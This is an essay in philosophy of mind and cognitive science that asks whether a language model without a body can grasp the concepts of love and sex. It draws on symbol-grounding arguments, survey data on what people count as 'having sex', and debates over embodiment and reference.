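# Whether an AI that has never had a body can learn what love and sex are

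## What the question asks, and what kind of concepts love and sex are

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about love and sex, but they have no bodies and no history of affection or desire. The question for philosophy of mind, psychology and AI research is whether such a system can learn what people mean by "love" and "sex", or can only learn to produce suitable sentences about them. Alan Turing touched on this question as early as 1948 in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He thought the sure way to build a thinking machine would probably be to give it cameras, microphones and wheels and let it roam the countryside finding things out for itself. Even then, he wrote, it would "still have no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people.

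Turing judged the roaming robot too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to work on a "brain" more or less without a body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. The tasks he considered for it included games, mathematics and codebreaking. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive, because it is the most human of these activities, but that it depended too much on the senses and locomotion to be feasible. If fluency is the test, he was wrong about language, but his remark about food, sex and sport is harder to settle.

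### Four things that "having the concept" can mean

A concept is an internal representation that a thinker uses to sort cases, draw inferences and think about something. People disagree about what else is needed to have a concept, and those who disagree about whether machines can have them often have different requirements in mind.

Suppose a couple, Marta and Joel, have been together for eleven years. At dinner with friends, Joel tells the story of how Marta once drove them to the wrong airport. Everyone laughs, including Marta, and she puts her foot on his under the table. In the car she says she is tired. He says he is too, and they both know from his tone that they will have sex before they sleep.

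A learner might classify all of this correctly, answering that the story was affectionate, that "tired" was an invitation, and that the same story would have been an attack on the morning after a quarrel. An examiner can use questions to test whether the learner sorts cases correctly and draws the right inferences.

Whether the learner's word "love" refers to what Marta and Joel have is a separate question. It may, because the learner got the word from people who had encountered love. Philosophers call this deference. A patient can likewise talk about his pancreas while relying on doctors to know what a pancreas is. Or the learner may only be rearranging a word that its readers connect with love, and its answers could be the same in either case.

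Knowing what it is like to feel that foot, or to sit in the car wanting to be home, is what philosophers call phenomenal knowledge. Love also moves people to act. If Marta fell ill, Joel would cancel his week without thinking about it. A learner could predict and explain this without being moved to do anything itself.

People, too, can have some of these without the others. A small child knows what it is like to love its mother, and is moved by her, but would get the airport story wrong. Someone whose desire has faded with age or illness may remember well what it was like but no longer feel it.

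Feeling and being moved seem to be part of *being in love*, not of having the concept of love. A doctor can have the concept of a migraine without ever having had one. So it doesn't follow that a machine that cannot love cannot know what love is. But the doctor has had other headaches and other pains, while a system that has never felt anything has no similar experience to start from. How much that matters is in dispute.

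### What reaches the learner

The answer also depends on the kind of AI. A text-only model is trained on written language, without images, sound or sensor data, so it can learn about the foot under the table only if somebody wrote it down. A model that also learns from images and video can learn from the look on Marta's face and the tone in which Joel says he is tired. But its data comes from scenes that someone chose to film, and people often performed the scenes of sex for the camera.

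A system that watched live would also see the dull stretches and the order of events. It might notice that Joel has told the airport story at six dinners and that Marta only began to laugh at the third. But it would still learn only by observing what others say and do. It would never act, feel a touch, or tease someone and see from their face that it had gone too far.

Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, makes much the same distinctions. He points out that most attempts to take language models beyond text have added vision, which leaves out touch, taste and smell, and he thinks people learn much of what they know about the world by acting in it. He was writing when most attention was still on GPT-3, a text-only model. Models that take in images are now common, but more video does not give them touch, taste, smell or experience of acting in the world.

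Grounding is a connection between a symbol and what it stands for that does not run only through other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known version of the worry that text provides only other symbols. For example, *Sex Redefined* (Hans, Gillen and Akande, 2010) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of sex as "sexually motivated phenomena or behavior", which does not help anyone who doesn't already know what a sexual motive is. Trott argues that grounding comes in kinds and degrees, and that understanding may too. Footage of people kissing connects the word "kiss" to something besides words, but it does much less to ground the word "want".

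Cameras sense the outside world, but people also sense the inside of their own bodies, including heartbeat, hunger, pain and sexual arousal. This is called interoception. It is separate from sensorimotor experience, which usually means the outward senses and bodily movement, so a robot with excellent eyes and hands could still have no interoception.

Psychologists often place a feeling on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how excited or calm). Arousal here is not specifically sexual, so someone agitated about missing a train is also highly aroused. Contentment is pleasant and calm, while infatuation is excited and can be pleasant or miserable at different times. A model can learn from text that people describe these states this way, but describing them well does not establish whether anything is ever pleasant or unpleasant for the model itself.

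### Love

The classical way to define a concept is to list features that every instance has and nothing else has. In her thesis, *Prototype analysis of the concepts of love and commitment*, Fehr reports that psychologists had tried and failed to define love this way, and she proposes treating it as a prototype concept instead. A prototype concept has better and worse examples, as a robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich is, and it need not have a sharp boundary.

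*The Concept of Love Viewed From a Prototype Perspective* (Fehr and Russell, 1991) tested this idea in six studies. People could reliably rank maternal love, romantic love, affection, love of work, self-love, infatuation and other kinds from better to poorer examples of love, although the category had fuzzy borders. These rankings also predicted several measures of how people mentally processed each kind, so they are probably more than an artefact of asking for ratings.

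Sexual desire belongs to some of these kinds of love and not to others. Regan, Kocan and Whitlock (1998), in *Ain't love grand!*, asked people to list the features of romantic love, then asked for ratings of how central each feature was. The central features included trust, honesty, and sexual attraction or desire. Fehr (1994), in *Prototype-Based Assessment of Laypeoples Views of Love*, notes that research had concentrated on romantic and passionate love, although friendship and family love may be more salient to ordinary people. A learner that knew love only from romance novels would have a concept weighted too heavily toward romance, even if it understood the novels fully.

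These studies are of limited use for the question about machines because they record only what people write down and how they rate it when a psychologist asks. That is the public side of the concept, the side that text preserves. A model that reproduced every list and rating would have shown that it can sort the words as people do, but "desire" would still be only one of the words it had sorted.

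The psychologist Robert Sternberg divided love into three components: intimacy, passion and commitment. The division is useful here because the three look so different to a learner. Passion is largely a bodily state. Intimacy is something two people build between them. Commitment is a decision, often accompanied by a ceremony, witnesses and paperwork.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing love is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) tentatively sorts the theories into love as a union of two people, as robust concern for someone, as a way of valuing someone, and as an emotion. On the usual account, an emotion evaluates its object, motivates the person who has it, and feels like something. If love is an emotion in this sense, a learner without feelings has never experienced one part of it.

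Harry Frankfurt, who holds a version of the robust concern view, writes that love "is neither affective nor cognitive. It is volitional." He means that love lies in fairly stable motives that shape what a person prefers and does, and much less in how things make the person feel. On this view, whether a machine has ever cared what happened to anybody matters more than whether it has ever had the bodily feelings that come with love.

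Another group of theories takes love to be a long pattern of emotions that ties two people together. One of Annette Baier's examples is amusement at the beloved's embarrassment, which lovers allow each other as long as it is tender. Joel's airport story is an example of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection that such amusement might simply be a bit cruel, and answers that this presumably depends on the history of the particular relationship. An outsider can follow such a history, at least partly, if enough of it is visible, so the live watcher would have an advantage over a model that reads only two paragraphs about each couple.

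Another view is that love is partly a social role. *What Is Love?* (2015) defends what Jenkins calls constructionist functionalism. On this theory, romantic love is whatever plays a certain functional role. Institutions, traditions and practices help to make up that role, but the states that fill it may not be socially constructed. Her later book, *What Love Is* (2017), describes love as "ancient biological machinery embodying a modern social role". The theory is attractive because it covers both neurochemistry and social practices such as weddings. *Love Drugs* is otherwise written to avoid depending on any one theory of love, but it also says that any plausible theory must give love at least these two sides. A review in Times Higher Education, *What Love Is and What It Could Be, by Carrie Jenkins*, complains that she never explains how the machinery embodies the role. That is a fair objection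 to a theory of love, but the distinction is still useful here because weddings leave a written record, while neurochemical responses mostly don't.

None of these is a theory of what it takes to *have the concept* of love, but they suggest different things a learner might be missing.

### Sex

"Sex" here covers an act, a desire, and the norms about what counts as sex, who may have it with whom, and what would be a betrayal. It does not refer to the division into male and female. In the car, Marta and Joel feel the desire but do not have sex.

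People's answers about what counts as sex show how much the concept depends on the norms. *Would you say you "had sex" if...?* (Sanders and Reinisch, 1999) reports the answers 599 students at a state university in the American Midwest gave in 1991. The question was whether they would say they "had sex" if a given behaviour was the most intimate one they had engaged in. Fifty-nine percent said no for oral-genital contact (95% confidence interval 54–63%), and 19% said no for penile-anal intercourse.

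In *What Do People Mean When They Say They “Had Sex”?* (2016), Peck, Manning and colleagues report more of the original figures and repeat the survey with 577 people. Hans and colleagues had asked 477 students the same question in 2007. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Most intimate behaviour | Sanders and Reinisch, asked in 1991 | Hans and colleagues, asked in 2007 | Peck and colleagues, published in 2016 |
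|---|---|---|---|
| Penile-vaginal intercourse | 99.5% | 98% | 97.4% |
| Penile-anal intercourse | 81% | 78% | 85.4% |
| Oral-genital contact | 40% | about 20% | about 58% |
| Touching genitals by hand | 14–15% | roughly 5–10% | 38–39% |
| Deep kissing | 2% | roughly 5–10% | 14.4% |

Differences in the middle rows may reflect who was sampled rather than a trend. The 2007 students came from a single course on human sexuality, while the 2016 sample was older, recruited largely through Facebook groups, and about a quarter gay, lesbian or bisexual. The order of the main acts is more reliable, and *Oral-Genital Contact and the Meaning of “Had Sex”* also reports it from several other studies. Some researchers use the term "technical virgins" for people who have had oral-genital contact but not intercourse and deny having had sex.

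In *Graded Structure in Sexual Definitions*, Horowitz and Bedford (2016) argue that "had sex" is a graded category like "bird". They use this to explain why people largely agree on which acts are better examples but differ over where the category ends. They had 300 people aged 18 to 30 rate 18 acts from 1 (definitely not sex) to 6 (definitely sex). Intercourse averaged 5.61, other genital contact such as oral or manual stimulation 3.46, and acts without genital contact 1.75. People divided over other genital contact, which lesbians rated 4.73 on average and heterosexual men 2.86. Every gay man who rated anal intercourse gave it a 6.

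Physical details can also change whether people count an act as sex. In a survey of 204 men and 282 women that Medical Xpress (2010) reported, 95% counted penile-vaginal intercourse as sex, but only 89% did if there was no ejaculation. Desire does little to make an act count. In Horowitz and Bedford's analysis, masturbating together over the phone was grouped with kissing and touching breasts, though both people presumably felt desire. The physical act alone is not always enough either. One lesbian respondent told Peck and colleagues that she does not sleep with men, and that if penile-vaginal intercourse happened to her "I would most likely call it rape."

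Horowitz and Bedford suspect that personal experience, along with context and how people manage their identities, contributes to the differences between their groups over what counts as sex, but they did not ask participants what they had done. Hans and colleagues did ask, and found no association between what students had experienced and what they counted as sex. This is only mildly encouraging for a learner with no experience at all, because most of those students had had intercourse and all of them had bodies.

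Hans and colleagues also suggest that the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal changed how young Americans classified oral sex. Their sample cannot establish this, but the suggestion is sensible. If it is right, the concept changed because of what people said on television, and a text-only model is well placed to pick up that kind of change. It is much less clear that it can pick up what Marta and Joel felt in the car. Love and sex both mix bodily, relational and conventional parts, and the answer may not be the same for each.

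## The view that a learner needs experience of its own

John Locke's theory of where ideas come from implies that no amount of reading could teach anyone what Marta and Joel felt in the car. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he held that people build complex ideas out of simple ones, which they get only from experience, either through the senses or by noticing what goes on in their own minds. He thought words could not give a simple idea to someone who lacked it. His example is a studious blind man who consulted his books and friends about visible things until he announced that he understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet.

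David Hume held that every simple idea, when it first appears, copies a simple impression, his word for a sensation or feeling while someone is having it. Philosophers now call this the copy principle. Hume applied it to passions as well as colours. *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) says that a selfish heart cannot easily conceive "the heights of friendship and generosity". By the same reasoning, a system with no feelings at all would presumably find them even harder to conceive.

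In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) says he often asks his students what "red" means. They answer that it is a colour, or they mention wavelengths and the cells of the eye. Small children know none of this and can still pick out red things.

Love is less obviously like red. Locke thought he could explain it in terms of something simpler, the delight that a thing tends to produce in you. To have the idea of love is to reflect on that delight, as a man who loves grapes does. Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), thought it "altogether impossible to give any definition" of love, because it is a simple impression, though he divided what he called the amorous passion into pleasure in beauty, bodily appetite and kindness. They disagree about whether anyone can define love, but both accounts rely on something the learner has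 to have felt.

Hume allowed one exception, that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade. This exception applies to the doctor who has never had a migraine, but not to a system that has never felt anything. People blind from birth know a good deal about colour, and Trott counts studies of them as evidence against Locke, but these people can hear, touch and want things.

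### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad makes an argument that does not depend on Locke's or Hume's psychology. He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word she looks up is defined in characters she cannot read, and looking those up leads only to more characters, so she never learns what any of the words is about.

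Harnad thinks that learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would be difficult but conceivable for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists manage something similar with ancient scripts, because they have a first language and know what people tend to write about. He thinks the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he compares a computer that only manipulates symbols to this second learner. The computer's output, like a book, has meaning only in the heads of the people who read it.

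In 1990 Harnad was arguing against programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as the part of a machine that could learn to recognise things. Today's language models are neural networks, but his argument still seems to apply to a text-only model, because the regress comes from what the learner receives and not from how the learner processes it. However, a dictionary gives a word an entry or two, while a model sees a common word in millions of sentences. The argument leaves open whether patterns on that scale can do what definitions cannot.

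Everybody has concepts of things they have never met, which is an obvious objection to this view. Harnad answers that only some words need direct grounding, and that others can inherit it from the words used to define them. Suppose a child has learned to recognise horses and stripes by looking at them. If someone then tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify her first zebra on sight.

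A celibate priest has touched people and felt desire, and he can work out much of the rest of what sex is from description. So on this view, a learner can know what sex is without having had it, but needs enough experience of the right kind to understand the description.

### How many words need experience behind them

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out how small the directly grounded part of a vocabulary could be. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. A set of words is a grounding set if someone who knows those words could learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

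Only circles of definitions can prevent this. If a dictionary defines A by B, B by C and C by A, a reader who knows none of the three cannot learn any of them from it. A grounding set must therefore contain at least one word from every circle in the dictionary. Mathematicians call the smallest such set a minimum feedback vertex set, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call it a minimal grounding set.

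To find one, they first removed every word that was not used to define any other, and repeated this until no such words were left. This left a "kernel" of roughly a tenth of the dictionary. They then used an optimisation program to search the kernel for the fewest words that break every circle of definitions. Nobody knows a fast method for the general problem, but the program found exact answers for two small dictionaries and, after several days, nearly minimal sets for two large ones.

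| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly minimal) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly minimal) |

Each dictionary has a vast number of different minimal sets, so there is no single answer to whether "love" and "sex" are among these few hundred words or whether a learner can define them from the others. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues report that kernel words are on average more frequent than the rest and that people learn them younger, but they left the study of individual words to later work.

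Suppose a dictionary defines love as deep affection, affection as fondness, and fondness as a mild kind of love. A grounding set needs at least one of these words. Any of the three would break this circle, so "love" may not be in every minimal set. If lexicographers define feelings mostly by other feelings, then a grounding set must include some word for a feeling. Merriam-Webster's definition of sex is more directly circular, because it relies on sexual motives.

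A lexicographer could avoid a circular definition by defining love through conduct, as whatever leads Joel to cancel his week when Marta is ill. A learner could then work out what "love" means without starting from any words for feelings. Hume would object that this definition leaves out the passion. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues' view is compatible with his objection, because they exclude new sensations from what language can convey to someone who has never had them.

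They also describe how a learner might ground a word for a feeling. To teach "glee", you point to someone who looks and acts gleeful and has reason to be, then to someone who doesn't. They think this works because people are good at inferring private experiences from public behaviour and share many experiences. A system with a camera could see the gleeful person, but if it had no feelings, it would lack the shared experience.

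They use "sensorimotor" more broadly than usual, to include emotion and other sensations from inside the body. They also think that categories come before words, and that having a category means doing the right thing with the right kind of thing. Their examples of what an animal might do include approaching, eating and mating. That would make sex one of the oldest categories.

The size of these sets is less certain than the logic, because the analysis ignores grammar and uses only the first meaning of each word. The researchers also think it "almost certainly false" that anyone learns one minimal set from experience and everything else from definitions. In their view, people learn from a mix of experience and description throughout life, but learning has to start with experience.

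### What Harnad says about language models

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) says that language models have not grounded even one minimal set and have no way to do so. He concludes that they cannot learn by description either. Being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes doesn't help a learner for whom "horse" is just another string. He says that models get by through "cheating", matching patterns across an enormous amount of text that grounded people wrote.

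He accepts that an ungrounded source can teach a grounded learner. If Joel asks a chatbot about jealousy and recognises himself in the answer, he has learned something, whether or not the chatbot's words are grounded.

Harnad argues that direct grounding comes from trial and error with corrective feedback. The learner has to act on things and find out when it has made a mistake, so images alone would not be enough. This is roughly how Joel learned how far he could tease Marta. He told the airport story, watched her face and told it a little differently the next time.

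Harnad was replying to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), who argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They say the models work with text that people have already given meaning. Harnad objects to the word "circumvent", but the two sides agree on most of the facts. If the text already has meaning, a model's word "love" might still refer to love by deference. Harnad also asks for a capacity in the learner itself.

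He also separates grounding from feeling. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad tells ChatGPT that it lacks both. A robot that could talk and act in the world just as a person does would have grounding, but he thinks we still couldn't explain how or why it felt anything, if it did. In the dialogue *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), Harnad says his confidence that language models do not feel comes from empathy, which he admits is fallible. That is weak support for a conclusion about love, since feeling is the part of the base most in doubt.

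The dictionary work shows that some words need a source of meaning outside the dictionary, and how few such words there might be. It does not establish that bodily trial and error is the only way to ground a word. Harnad assumes that the source must be sensorimotor. This assumption is plausible for "horse" and more plausible for "itch", but anyone who thinks that use in a community can give a word its meaning will not accept it.

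### Re-running the body

In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues that we use concepts by partly re-running earlier brain states. Someone thinking about a chair re-runs some of the states their brain was in when they saw chairs and sat in them. He thinks the brain can re-run inner states such as emotions too. If he is right, someone thinking about love partly revives having been held or having missed somebody, which a system that was never in such states could not do.

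Trott finds considerable evidence that people do this when they understand language, but much less evidence that they need to. He also raises the problem of abstract words, since it is hard to say what anyone would re-run for "chance". By one estimate he cites, a five-word utterance has a 73% probability of containing a word as abstract as "idea".

Love is abstract in the sense that nobody can touch it, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out that "concrete" can also mean close to the senses, and that emotions are concrete in this sense. Love therefore fits Barsalou's theory better than the concept of chance does. Even so, a theory of how human brains store a concept doesn't show that other systems couldn't store it differently. Supporters of embodiment can fairly reply, as *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues, that the fluency of bodiless models does not discredit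 the claim that human language depends on the body to some degree.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract concepts such as love largely through things they experience more directly. Couples talk about love as a journey when they say that they have come a long way or that the relationship isn't going anywhere, and as a physical force when they speak of sparks and electricity. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), Lakoff and Johnson trace the link between affection and warmth to early childhood, when children feel warm while being held affectionately.

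If they are right, the concept of love draws on bodily experience even where it seems most abstract. But people write metaphors down freely, so a text-only model can learn that lovers reach crossroads and what they tend to do there. On this view, the model still lacks any experience of travelling or of warmth, so the problem of grounding "love" becomes that of grounding "warm". Metaphors also vary between languages. Trott gives the example of musical pitch, which English speakers call high or low and Farsi speakers call thin or thick. At least some of the mapping therefore comes from the language and not directly from the body.

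Hubert Dreyfus was more concerned with what a body makes a person care about. He made his case in "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" (1967) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of that time worked from lists of facts and rules. Any real situation contains far more facts than a program can go through, and a rule for choosing the relevant ones needs further rules for applying it. Dreyfus argued that people mostly avoid this problem because their skills and needs make some things stand out. Joel wants something and knows Marta's voice, so one meaning of "tired" is obvious to him without his going through every possible meaning.

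Dreyfus used falling in love as one of his examples. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and he then sees his earlier life as having lacked her. He discovers this need by living through it, rather than starting with a goal that someone then satisfies. A learner with no needs could read about such a change but could not undergo it.

Language models pick out the relevant details in a story without anyone writing rules of relevance for them, so Dreyfus's objection to rule-based programs does not directly apply to them. His point about needs still applies, though it seems to be more about being in love than about knowing what love is. The sociologist Harry Collins replies that a language may need speakers with bodies without every learner needing much of a body.

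### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument as applied to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and write to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

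The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with general praise, which may satisfy A. But when a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, asks what to do, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it does not know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

Bender and Koller distinguish form, the marks that pass along the cable, from meaning, which they take to be the relation between the marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* quotes their conclusion that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If the islanders were lovers, the octopus would soon learn that "I miss you" usually gets the reply "I miss you too", and it would send this at the right moment without having missed anyone.

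The bear example poorly predicted what machines would be able to write. Bender and Koller gave a version of A's plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced nonsense, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only the letters of two people who had little to say about bears, while a modern model has read accounts by people who met them. The octopus therefore had two handicaps, too little text and no contact with the world, and larger models have removed only the first.

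Better answers don't affect the argument of principle, because they are still only form. So no conversation can refute it, but someone who doubts its definition of meaning also has no independent reason to accept its conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from 2026, describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether such systems understand what they read.

The other change is that many current models also learn from images, so they are no longer trained on form alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* assumes that current combinations of text and other data give only shallow understanding, and asks whether they can lead to understanding like a human's.

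### A test that a bodiless system should fail

The cognitive scientist Robert French made a testable prediction in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He argued that only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass Turing's test of conversation. He said an examiner could expose anything else by asking about associations that people have but have never thought about.

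French suggested asking the machine to rate things such as how good a jacket is as a blanket, how good a purse is as a weapon, or how well the name "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. The examiner puts the same questions to ordinary people beforehand and compares the machine's ratings with theirs. People answer easily although nobody taught them the answers. French thought the ratings drew on countless small associations from a lifetime in a human body, which no programmer could write out. An examiner interested in love might ask how good a clean kitchen is as an apology, or a cold hand on the back of the neck as a greeting.

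A psychologist and a doctoral student described a similar test in an article for The Conversation. They asked GPT-3 whether a paper map or a stone would be better for fanning coals, and whether a warm thermos or a hairpin would be better for smoothing a skirt. GPT-3 chose the stone and the hairpin. Across the full set of questions, it did better than a language model from about twenty years earlier but significantly worse than people.

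GPT-4 got these questions right, but then wrongly judged that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with its bottom cut off. The writers could not tell whether it had improved because it was larger, had learned from images, or had seen similar questions before. Both models are long out of date, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what a bodiless system can do now.

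French overlooked the possibility that a machine could learn the associations without anyone writing them out. People leave traces of them throughout what they write, and a model can pick these up even if nobody has noticed them. Harnad calls this store of text "a superhuman database of crib notes". He would not be impressed by a machine that matched human ratings, but French's prediction would have failed. If French is even partly right, models should match people worst on associations that people often feel but seldom write down, including many to do with affection and sex.

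## The view that immersion in human language is enough

People who think language is enough believe that a system can pick up the associations French had in mind, and much else, by learning to predict text. On this view, a learner that masters the language also learns the concepts of love and sex.

### What predicting the next word rewards

A language model in training takes in a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the writer actually used. The penalty is 3.9 if the model gave that word one chance in fifty, and 0.7 if it gave it one chance in two. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

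Part of what the model picks up is the company that words keep. "Widow" and "mourner" turn up in similar sentences, so similar internal numbers help to predict what follows each of them. This is distributional learning. Knowing which words go together is some help with the following sentence, but not enough:

> Three years after the funeral, Daniel still slept on the left side of the bed, and when his daughter offered to clear Ruth's coats out of the hall he thanked her and said he

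A good continuation is "liked them where they were". Someone going only by the last few words would expect Daniel to accept, because people who thank someone for an offer usually take it up. To do better, the model has to infer that the funeral was Ruth's and that Ruth was Daniel's wife. It has to connect the half-empty bed with the coats, since he is keeping her place with both. It also has to account for Daniel talking to his daughter, which means he will probably give a mild reason rather than announce that he still loves Ruth.

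If Daniel had moved to the middle of the bed within a week, "would be glad of the space" would be a better guess. His love for Ruth explains the bed, the coats and the refusal, though the word "love" never appears. A model that kept track of his love would predict all three better.

Training rewards a model for predicting the right word, however it does so. A model might get some words right with a crude rule, for example that people in sentences containing "funeral" and "still" tend to keep things. That rule fails for widowers who were glad their wives were gone, and millions of training stories will include many of them. Training therefore favours something closer to tracking what the characters feel, but this doesn't establish that any particular model has learned to do it.

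Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain why text might be enough to learn from. People's concepts produced the text, so it carries traces of how those concepts fit together, just as the moon's movements carry enough traces of gravity for someone to build a theory of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill also draw on the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct a system with many. For example, someone who records only a pendulum's position can work out its speed by comparing successive readings.

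The analogy also implies a limit. A record can reveal only what affects it, so if some part of being in love doesn't affect anything people write, an AI cannot learn about that part by reading.

Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the spot where a zinc ion would sit. A text-only model might likewise describe a feeling in all the right words. Whether it would then have the concept of that feeling depends on what gives a concept its meaning.

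### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think Bender and Koller simply assumed that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and what it stands for. Their main counterexample is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but a country could issue stamps made of glass or too small to see, and some existing stamps are only barcodes. Nobody has considered everything that might count as a stamp, so knowing the word cannot mean knowing everything it refers to.

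Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to the thinker's other concepts. For example, people know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards arrived, people understood at once that they could buy stamps with them, because they connect stamps with payment and their idea of payment had grown to include credit cards.

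The theory fits love fairly well. When text messages arrived, nobody needed to see an example to know that people could use them to flirt, propose or break someone's heart. Much of what people know about love is also how it relates to other things, such as that it makes people jealous and that it can outlast the person loved. A learner can know from reading alone that somebody who says "I love him but I don't care what happens to him" needs to explain what they mean.

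Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, like colour or valence, that matters for some concepts and not for others. Valence surely matters for love. They also grant that the models of 2022 lacked knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words, and that experience of acting and perceiving may lead to the most human-like understanding. So they claim only that text can supply important parts of a concept, not the whole.

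One objection is that some of a word's connections are to things outside language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) gives the example of "This is a cat", a sentence that should connect with what the speaker perceives and with what people then do. Similarly, Marta tells Joel she loves him because of how she feels, and he acts on his own love when he cancels his plans for the week. A text-only model has the connections between sentences, but not the feelings that lead to them or the actions that follow. Philosophers also dispute whether relations among words could ever determine what the words are about.

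*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the people working on language processing agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the assumption that thinking requires sensing. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses, including the inner bodily ones, and has no mental imagery. It might start with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

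He considers several theories that might supply such a reason and gives much the same reply to each. He finds it plausible that some concepts are partly made of sensory experience and that some thinking depends on the body. But to rule out a pure thinker, this would have to be true of *all* concepts and *all* thinking, which he finds much less plausible, especially for mathematics.

The pure thinker would gain a lot if it could also read and write. After reading enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, roughly as people do who know him only from newspapers. But its grasp of "red", "painful" and "loud" would be incomplete. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a character in a thought experiment who has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows about colour only from study.

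Chalmers does not discuss love or sex, but by his reasoning, sexual desire presumably belongs with "painful", while the promises and legal documents of commitment are more like "Obama". He supposes that pure thinkers are conscious, and he does not claim that any language model thinks. He argues only that a lack of senses would not by itself prevent a language model from thinking.

### Borrowing a word from people who know

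Most people who talk about Obama got the name from somebody else, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that much of our vocabulary works like this. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell his example of elms and beeches, which many English speakers cannot tell apart. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, so his word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam explains this partly by the speaker's deference to people who know about trees.

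Tyler Burge went further, making what Chalmers considers a plausible case that people can possess any concept through deference, even the concept of two.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply the idea to language models. Suppose some ants crawling through the sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. He has read one line about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants' marks mean nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel.

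The history of the name connects Luke to Peano, running from Peano through other speakers to the line Luke read. A model's training text has the same kind of history. If one mistaken line is enough for Luke, millions of sentences by people who have been in love might connect a model's word "love" to love, even if the model gets a good deal about love wrong.

An obvious objection is that Luke belongs to the community that uses the name and a model may not. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the answer depends on whether a model belongs, and they do not claim to settle that question. If belonging means drawing the inferences that other speakers draw, models should have little trouble, since they learn connections between words.

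Intention is a harder problem, since Luke's word may refer to Peano only because he intends, at least implicitly, to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a model shouldn't be held to a higher standard than a small child, who uses words successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. They think it plausible that models learn to represent what speakers intend, because doing so helps them predict words. But representing someone else's intention is not the same as having one, and they leave open whether models have even the kind of intention a child has. They also mention Lederman and Mahowald, who think models' words refer even though models are outside the speech community.

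Their last case is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would count him as a member of the community. But Izzy has a heartbeat, gets hungry, and presumably wants to get out. These are good reasons to take him at his word, but they don't apply to a text-only model.

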